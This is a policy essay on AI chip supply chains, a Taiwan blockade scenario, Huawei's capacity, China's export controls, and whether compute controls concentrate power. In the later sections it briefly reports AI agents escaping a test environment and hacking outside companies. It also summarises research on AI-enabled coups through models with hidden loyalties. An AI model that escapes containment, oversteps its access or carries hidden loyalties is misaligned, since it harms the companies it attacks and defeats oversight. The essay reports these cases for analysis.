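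An analysis for the US government estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy up to $2.5 trillion. In 2024 Bloomberg's economists estimated $5 trillion, with China losing nearly 9 per cent of its output and the United States about 3 per cent. These figures cover much more than chips, and they predate most of the current spending on AI data centres, so the estimate for the United States is probably too low now.

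Critics doubt that Beijing would weigh the consequences this way. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, has argued that China's leaders don't behave in ways that look rational to audiences in democracies. The absence of an invasion since TSMC became indispensable is also thin evidence that the company deters one, because China did not invade Taiwan in the four decades before TSMC existed either.

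Others accept that the shield exists but think it is weakening. Every factory in Arizona gives the United States a little less reason to fight for the ones in Taiwan. Lutnick argued the reverse in 2025, saying that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan while depending on it for the chips to do so. Compute controls also weaken the shield. If the United States won't let TSMC make China's best AI chips, China loses less when TSMC stops production, though it still buys many ordinary chips from the island.

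The factories may also attract pressure, though an invader would probably gain little from capturing them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate because they rely on constant help from abroad, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines there. A blockade avoids this problem because China would only need to decide which ships could leave, and it could loosen or tighten the blockade during negotiations. A blockade would also threaten Taiwan's power supply, since the island imports about 95 per cent of its energy and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, which fuels much of its electricity. In Farrell and Newman's terms, China would gain the chokepoint effect through its navy, without any legal authority over TSMC.

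### If the supply stopped

Suppose that new AI chips stopped arriving on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. (Its count in January 2026 was more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).) The stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would stand at 60 million when the supply stopped. If the supply had continued and the stock had tripled once more, it would have reached 180 million a year later.

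With normal growth, two-thirds of the chips running at the end of 2027 would be less than a year old, so an owner has to keep buying just to keep its share. The table assumes ownership shares at the start of 2027 are the same as at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Share at the start of 2027 | Share a year later, supply continues | Share a year later, supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, if it buys no more chips | 25% | 8% | 25% |
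| The five hyperscalers, if they buy no more | 71% | 24% | 71% |
| A newcomer that buys a tenth of the year's output, if there is any | 0% | 7% | 0% |

A training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the old US reporting threshold, would take about 340,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days if the chips ran at 34 per cent of maximum speed, as Heim and colleagues assume. That is 0.6 per cent of the frozen stock, so the world would have plenty of hardware for such runs. But a newcomer could get that many chips only by buying them second-hand or renting them from an owner who was already using them.

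OpenAI and Anthropic would also be exposed, because they rent nearly all their compute. Some of their contracts would protect them for years, but SpaceX can reportedly end Anthropic's lease in Memphis with 90 days' notice. The earlier calculation about wrongful refusals would also become less favorable to the two companies, because the shortage would last as long as the blockade and a landlord could immediately rent the chips to someone else.

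In a real blockade, TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung and Intel would still make some chips. So would Chinese foundries, which don't depend on TSMC, so China's share would rise from its present 5 per cent or so. If 5 per cent of existing chips failed each year without being replaced, 60 million would shrink to about 51 million in three years, though better algorithms would still let the remaining chips do more. Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome the freeze, but it would keep the existing leaders in front and push research towards algorithms, which compute controls barely affect.

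### What a control regime would lose

A threat to withhold chips works only while there are chips to withhold. During a blockade of Taiwan, BIS could still refuse a licence, but the refusal would matter little to a Chinese or Malaysian buyer if nobody could deliver the chips anyway. Washington would also lose the power to reward, because it could not provide the reliable supply it had promised to governments that accepted its conditions, as Singapore is trying to do.

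The remaining power would lie with whoever controlled installed chips, so the hyperscalers and the states that host their data centres would matter more, and ASML and TSMC much less. A regime that relied on export licences would have to move, in the middle of a military crisis, to supervising cloud companies or using off switches that nobody has yet built into chips. An arrangement such as Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly track new chips, would also give one of its two partners the ability to close the main factory.

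Moving production out of Taiwan reduces this danger, but moving it to the United States gives the US government more control. The US government now has to work through Taiwanese companies and a Taiwanese government, which can bargain, delay and sometimes refuse, but it could give orders directly to a factory in Phoenix. Kumamoto is a better hedge because it is out of reach of a blockade of Taiwan and under Japanese jurisdiction, but so far TSMC plans only one 3-nanometre factory there.

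## Chinese chips and the growth of a second set of gatekeepers

Chinese foundries would keep working through a blockade of Taiwan, and in peacetime they are China's main way out of US export controls. If they start making enough good AI chips, the US government will lose some of its power to deny chips to Chinese buyers, and the Chinese government will gain a similar power over anyone who relies on Chinese chips.

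### What China has to replace

China needs substitutes for four things that the United States and its allies control. Most of the figures in the table come from a report by Epoch AI on Huawei's plans, which Somala and Bye (2026) summarise in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

| What AI chips need | Main suppliers outside China | China's substitute | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finest lithography | ASML | Older deep ultraviolet machines | China's own EUV machines unlikely before 2030 |
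| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC, 224 million transistors per mm² for Nvidia's Rubin | SMIC, 113 million per mm² | Half the density, probably until 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and the smaller XMC | About two generations behind, enough for some 240,000 Huawei chips this year |
| Programming software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN | Years behind, but good enough to run models for the public |

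The older lithography machines use longer-wavelength light, so SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and adds defects, which matter more as chips get larger. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, the yield for an 800 mm² chip would be only 12 per cent.

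Huawei seems to have designed its newest AI chip around this problem. The Ascend 910C, its 2025 flagship, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two pieces of about 400 mm². At the phone chip's defect rate, the smaller size would raise the share of good pieces from 18 to 35 per cent. It also reduces computing power, from about 0.76 of an H100's in the 910C to about half in the 950. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had noted from Huawei's published plans that the 2026 chip would be weaker than the one before it.

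Memory limits Huawei even more this year. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires moving a lot of data to and from memory. Huawei makes a version of the 950 for each stage. The version for processing prompts probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already produces in quantity, which saves the scarce high-bandwidth memory for the other version.

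Software is the hardest part to measure. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimates put Huawei well behind on the number of chips and much further behind on computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
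|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total for 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of the estimate. These figures are theoretical, and weaker software probably lowers the performance Huawei's customers get in practice. But Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking far more of them into one system (384 now, and 8,192 in a system due this quarter, against 72 in an Nvidia rack). At its September conference, Huawei brought forward its plans for new chips and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

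Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, Epoch AI) estimates that the campus runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs, equivalent to some 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were installed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity.

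The estimate is rough (90 per cent interval 36,000 to 141,000), but even the top of that range is about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched for bigger Chinese sites and found two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger is still big enough to matter to anyone who wants to limit dangerous AI, even though controls keep China far behind the largest American clusters. Running for 100 days at 34 per cent of maximum speed, the rate used in earlier examples, it could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than double the old US reporting threshold.

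Huawei's chips are also now in commercial use. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (fragments of words). Answers began after a median wait of 277 milliseconds and then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was already in a cache, which shortens the wait.

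Serving a finished model is easier than training one, so this does not undo the R2 failure. But Shan and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that each company supplies what the other lacks, because Huawei has no leading laboratory to test its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or possibly 2027.

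### Whether the controls backfired

Some argue that American controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* recounts Eric Xu of Huawei saying in 2025 that controls had forced the company to build its own supply chain or risk obsolescence. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) describes Huawei's addition to the Entity List in 2019 as the moment when many Chinese technology companies first realized that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. A plausible mechanism is that laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips and find their faults, which Huawei then fixes, making the chips easier for the next laboratory to use.

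The Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, concluded from both companies' plans that Huawei was falling further behind. American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months because of the controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

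The two camps are partly measuring different things. Epoch AI estimates how much compute Huawei could produce using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and compares it with Nvidia's output by multiplying two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects the first factor to fall to 11 by 2028 and the second to rise to 9, which would leave Nvidia producing about 100 times as much. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, as the first camp would expect, but Chinese chips are falling further behind Nvidia's, as the second camp would expect.

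The gap between Huawei and Nvidia doesn't show how Huawei would have done without export controls. The best evidence on that comes from the parts inside its chips. A teardown of the 910C found silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix. Huawei got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, and it stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the months before the United States restricted them. Huawei used foreign parts when it could get them, so the controls are probably holding its output down.

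The same evidence weakens the case that export controls have backfired. Ascend production grew fast in 2025, but it relied largely on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, about 510,000 will contain stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, another 750,000 will use slower memory, and only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The smuggled share is close to a guess, inferred from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be a much better test of whether the controls backfired than anything so far.

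Good Chinese models are weak evidence for either camp, because their makers did not rely on Chinese chips alone. According to Parekh's newsletter post *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), they also relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, all of which Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off in November. A forecast in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the rented chips alone at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, more than everything Huawei will make this year.

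Some of Huawei's demand comes from the Chinese state. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington released it, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. If American controls were the only reason to buy from Huawei, relaxing them should have brought customers back to Nvidia. The state also wanted a domestic chip industry before the 2019 listing. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the economist Gerard DiPippo's view that Chinese governments will keep supporting such industries even if growth is weak.

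The controls probably made private companies cooperate with a policy they would otherwise have dodged, which supports the view that the controls backfired. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Without the controls, then, China would most likely have a subsidised chip industry with reluctant customers, and Huawei would still be buying from TSMC. Compared with that outcome, the controls have increased the effort going into Chinese chips but reduced the number and quality of the chips produced.

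The argument that export controls will backfire is stronger for the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which would raise density without EUV machines, though the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. China is fairly strong in the packaging work this requires, and the controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the last quarter. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser circuits two years before Huawei does, so catching up is far from assured.

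### China's own gates

China already has a chokepoint comparable to ASML's, since it refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets. Its restrictions on magnets were effective in the 2025 trade talks because of that share.

The government has kept expanding the system around these controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry improved its procedure for handling public reports of violations of controls on strategic minerals, to give "full play to the role of social oversight" (MOFCOM, 2026, translated by the newsletter Sinocism). The same month, it put ten American organisations on its export control list in response to a longer American list of "Chinese military companies" (MOFCOM, 2026, press conference). In February it had put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, on the control list and another 20, including the carmaker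 Subaru, on a watch list. Its stated aim was to halt Japan's "re-militarization" (Sinocism, 2026, translation). None of these measures concerned AI, but they illustrate how a government that controls a chokepoint can use it in any dispute.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Beijing's newest proposal, a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, 23 of them in AI. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the government would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that consultation closed on 15 November, but that exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft was published.

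The Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds. A large model would need a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Exporters would also need a licence for models trained on data the state considers important, and could not export models trained on data it classes as "core".

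The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but anyone can download it, so it is exempt. Two models above the size limit, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, are exempt for the same reason. Baidu has not released ERNIE 5.0, which is also above the limit, so transferring it abroad would need a licence.

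This exemption is generous to foreign users, but it covers models that are already public, which no government could recall anyway. Once a company in Brazil has downloaded a model, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off, an assurance no chip seller can offer. The exemption gives much less assurance about future models. The ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, so a developer may still need permission before it first releases a powerful model. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

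The controls affect Chinese companies most. The start-up Manus developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Despite the move, Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus had abandoned it by August.

### Whether a second seller makes buyers freer

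Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, call someone dominated if another party has unchecked power over them, even if that party never uses it. A single chip supplier dominates its customers in this sense, however well it treats them. A rival supplier looks like an obvious remedy. In 1956, for example, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union.

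A second gatekeeper gives buyers more freedom if they need approval from only one of the two, and less if they need it from both. If each of two governments independently refuses 30 per cent of applicants, a Brazilian company that can buy from either side goes without chips 9 per cent of the time. A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's H200 needs both an American licence and Beijing's tolerance, so it fails to get the chip 51 per cent of the time.

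Each bloc therefore has a reason to make outsiders, too, get permission from both, and both have started to do so by issuing opposing warnings about Ascend chips. The United States policed its own side in much the same way during the Cold War. After the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, Congress barred the company's products from the American market for three years.

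Malaysia may be the first real test. In September it was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a government AI system costing about $494 million and meant to keep national data under domestic control, but nobody had announced a decision (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). The American licence requirement of November gives Malaysia more reason to buy from Huawei, but its reliance on American investment makes doing so riskier.

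Huawei is expanding its AI chip business abroad. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers have been able to rent clusters of its newest chips since 30 November. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes foreign demand to geopolitics and to customers wanting more than one supplier. Huawei is also entering South Korea, an American ally (Uko, 2026, *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*), and has considered Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Its chips could be competitive on price for some work. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates answers.

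Few Chinese chips are available to sell abroad. If Huawei exported a tenth of this year's output, all its foreign customers together would share about 88,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much computing power as Horinger. Buyers gain little leverage by threatening to leave Nvidia for Huawei while Huawei can't supply its customers at home. They may gain more in the 2030s if Washington and Beijing haven't closed off that option by then.

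Choosing one supplier can also make it hard to switch to another later. A ministry that writes its software for CANN will find it expensive to return to CUDA, and will then depend on Beijing for spare parts and upgrades as it used to depend on Washington. DeepSeek's published code helps slightly because it runs on both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A second seller also weakens any limits meant to prevent dangerous AI, since a laboratory that an American cloud company refused for good reason could turn to Huawei.

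## How concentrated power would be without compute controls

The five hyperscalers raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63 to 71 per cent in about two years, while no American law limited how much computing power a domestic company could buy. If Washington had introduced a licensing system in early 2024, critics would probably have blamed it for the rise.

The effect of compute controls on the concentration of power is the difference between concentration under the controls and counterfactual concentration, the level without them. Suppose the two largest developers would hold 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2030 under a licensing system. If they would hold 60 per cent without it, the system adds 10 percentage points to their share. If they would hold 80 per cent without it, the system reduces their share by 10 points, even though 70 per cent still looks alarming.

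Nobody can observe the world without compute controls once they exist, so any estimate of how concentrated power would be depends on which alternative one imagines. Advocates of controls tend to imagine an open race between AI companies, while critics tend to imagine strong models spreading to everyone. A government could also take charge of AI companies informally, without any rules about compute.

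### If the companies simply race

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the company with the most customers can spend the most on its next model. Almost no one can now afford the sums involved. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The leading laboratories can't keep quadrupling their compute indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep up that pace only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Growth would probably slow instead, but by then a few companies would hold most of the chips.

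AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap between those companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of its development work to its own models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both are heading for a system that makes research ten times faster. A gets there first and in the next three months does thirty months' worth of work at the old speed. B then gets the same speed-up. On the calendar A is still three months ahead, but its lead in ability has grown from three months' progress to thirty. (B may close some of the gap by hiring A's staff or training on A's outputs.)

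*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use a lead in AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, but AI could do their jobs instead. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody inside an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into models that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people might keep exclusive control of AI abilities in cyberattack, weapons design or strategy that nobody else can match.

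That last route depends on concentration within companies as well as among them. If AI does most of the research, fewer employees know what the best model is doing, and fewer can object. Nobody has yet tried any of these routes with the systems Davidson and colleagues have in mind, so the case rests on the mechanism being plausible.

None of the routes to a coup needs compute controls. Hiding a loyalty in a model would, if anything, be easier in an unregulated market, where no inspector looks for one. But Davidson and colleagues also want several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy from more than one supplier. Controls that left a single licensed developer would rule that out, so the coup argument supports inspecting large developers much more clearly than limiting their number.

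### If strong models spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and factories are slow to reorganise around a new tool. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands.

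They object that the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to stop that ability from spreading has to police more and more people. To make that manageable, they argue, the government favours a few companies it can supervise, which gives those companies and the government more power over everyone else. They add that society meanwhile depends on a few similar models, so one flaw affects everybody, and defenders get little practice against the dangerous ability before it leaks. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that many proposed defences against superintelligence "require a concentration of both corporate and government power", and that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden.

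The alternative is resilience, which means spreading the defences out. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts the two approaches: "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." It also concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and that they may be forced into extraordinary measures if they don't. So if governments merely declined to control compute, the resilient world that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might not arise.

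Recent evidence does favour diffusion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But those models come from developers with large clusters, who could stop releasing them. Open release was in dispute this summer. Willison (2026) describes an open letter, which Anthropic did not sign, defending freely downloadable models. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, which warned about misuse and authoritarian governments but said the company had never advocated a ban.

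The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. The speed of that spread affects how much power company A can gain from its thirty months' worth of progress. If A must first spend years persuading hospitals and banks to change, B catches up long before A can do much with its lead. If A can use the lead directly, in its own research or in cyberattacks, three months may be enough. Armies are also a poor example of slow diffusion, because they can adopt a tool by order.

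A world without compute controls would also have competition law. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market and proposes the remedies that legislators once used on railways. These resemble the duty to serve and the break-up already considered for cloud companies. They would target concentration without restricting anyone's access to AI, but a forecast that assumed them would be optimistic.

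### If the state takes over informally

In 2026 the US government put severe pressure on Anthropic without restricting its access to chips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

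President Trump also banned Anthropic from the whole government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts split over them. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised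 work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about its own purchases, since no army wants equipment that might refuse an order. The order to contractors is harder to defend. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, and two of its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, also sell to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order's phrase "any business" includes renting out a data centre. Without Judge Lin's ruling, a dispute about contract terms could have threatened Anthropic's supply of compute, even with no compute law involved.

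Competition didn't protect Anthropic much either. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand employees urging their companies to hold the same line as Anthropic, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had rejected. Competition among several good laboratories limits both what each can charge the state and what each can refuse.

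A state can already hurt an AI company badly without compute controls. Controls would add less to that power than critics suggest, but they could create a different and worse problem by weakening court review. Anthropic got judges to examine the government's reasons for acting against it, and won one of its two cases. If Congress required a domestic licence to train models and copied the exemptions in export law, officials could do similar damage with hardly any review.

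### When controls add to concentration

Compute controls are less likely to concentrate power if the people who run them have to obey them too. Export licensing doesn't restrict Google's clusters but keeps chips from Google's foreign competitors, so it strengthens the leader. A cap on the size of training runs that applied to every company would constrain the leader most, because only the leader wants to exceed it. A pause built into the hardware would also constrain the leader most, provided no owner or government could exempt itself.

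The cost of compliance also matters, because much of it is fixed. If audits, risk assessments and resident inspectors cost $50 million a year, that would equal about 0.13 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending, which is now running at nearly $40 billion a year. For a laboratory with a budget of $200 million, it would be a quarter of the budget. Rules that apply only above a certain size avoid this problem, as long as the threshold is set sensibly.

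Third, how quickly a given AI ability gets cheaper determines how long a compute barrier can keep anyone from acquiring it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another.

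If an ability costs $1,000 per task when it first appears and outsiders can pay at most $10, the price has to fall 100-fold before they can use it. If the price falls 13-fold each year, that takes about 1.8 years (log 100 / log 13).

| Price gap that outsiders have to close | Years at 3.2-fold a year | Years at 13-fold a year | Years at 24.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
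| 100-fold | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

These prices cover only the use of a model, which someone must first train and then either release or lose to theft. A regime that also bound the companies that publish open models would therefore make outsiders wait longer than the table suggests. Even so, a gatekeeper's power over any single ability probably lasts a few years at most, though each new generation of models renews its power over the newest abilities.

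This partly reconciles the two camps. Controls on the largest clusters would give those in charge of them a temporary privilege that is renewed every year. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry becomes acute when a government also tries to restrict last year's AI capabilities, because it then has to control ever smaller buyers.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and more than 1,300 within days. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build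 the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

The letter does not restrict anyone by itself. Its signatories want the option of slowing down, but their employers would find it hard to do so alone. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do. An agreement between them could also look like a cartel. Amodei's September essay acknowledged that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, points out that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted.

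A single developer that slows down alone achieves little. Anthropic recently delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each laboratory, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its next one. The government could also block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland's median estimate is that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months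 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

The wait would apply to a leading laboratory, including Anthropic, and could narrow the leader's advantage considerably. In the earlier example of companies A and B, if A has to wait 75 days before using its new system for research and B doesn't, A's lead grows to only seven and a half months' worth of progress instead of thirty. If B also has to wait when it reaches the same point, the lead still grows to thirty. The rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". It would hold back only the leader if that means greater than anything on the market, but not if it means greater than the company's own last model.

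Amodei had earlier suggested another method, limiting how much compute a laboratory may spend on making its models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how that might work. Each company would log every job its chips run, and auditors would check the logs. In their illustration, work on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. Dean and Larsen think that with enough safeguards the error could stay around 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Such a rule doesn't deny anyone chips, so the usual objection to gatekeepers hardly applies. However, a company that had to cut research could use the spare chips to win more customers.

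Amodei now prefers blocking models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh observes that this, combined with the power to stop training, comes close to requiring a licence to train. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but did not say who would enforce them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He said the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

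Sacks is right about fixed costs, as the $50 million example shows. But Amodei's principles are addressed to frontier developers and wouldn't apply to a hospital adapting a small model. Sacks's objection gets stronger with time, because a capability threshold that Congress fixed in 2027 would cover smaller companies as training got cheaper, eventually including the firms he has in mind. If Congress let the threshold rise with the frontier, small firms would stay exempt, but so would models with abilities that had seemed too dangerous to release a few years earlier. VandeHei and Allen note that many safety advocates worry about small downloadable models, and covering those models would impose some of the burden Sacks objects to.

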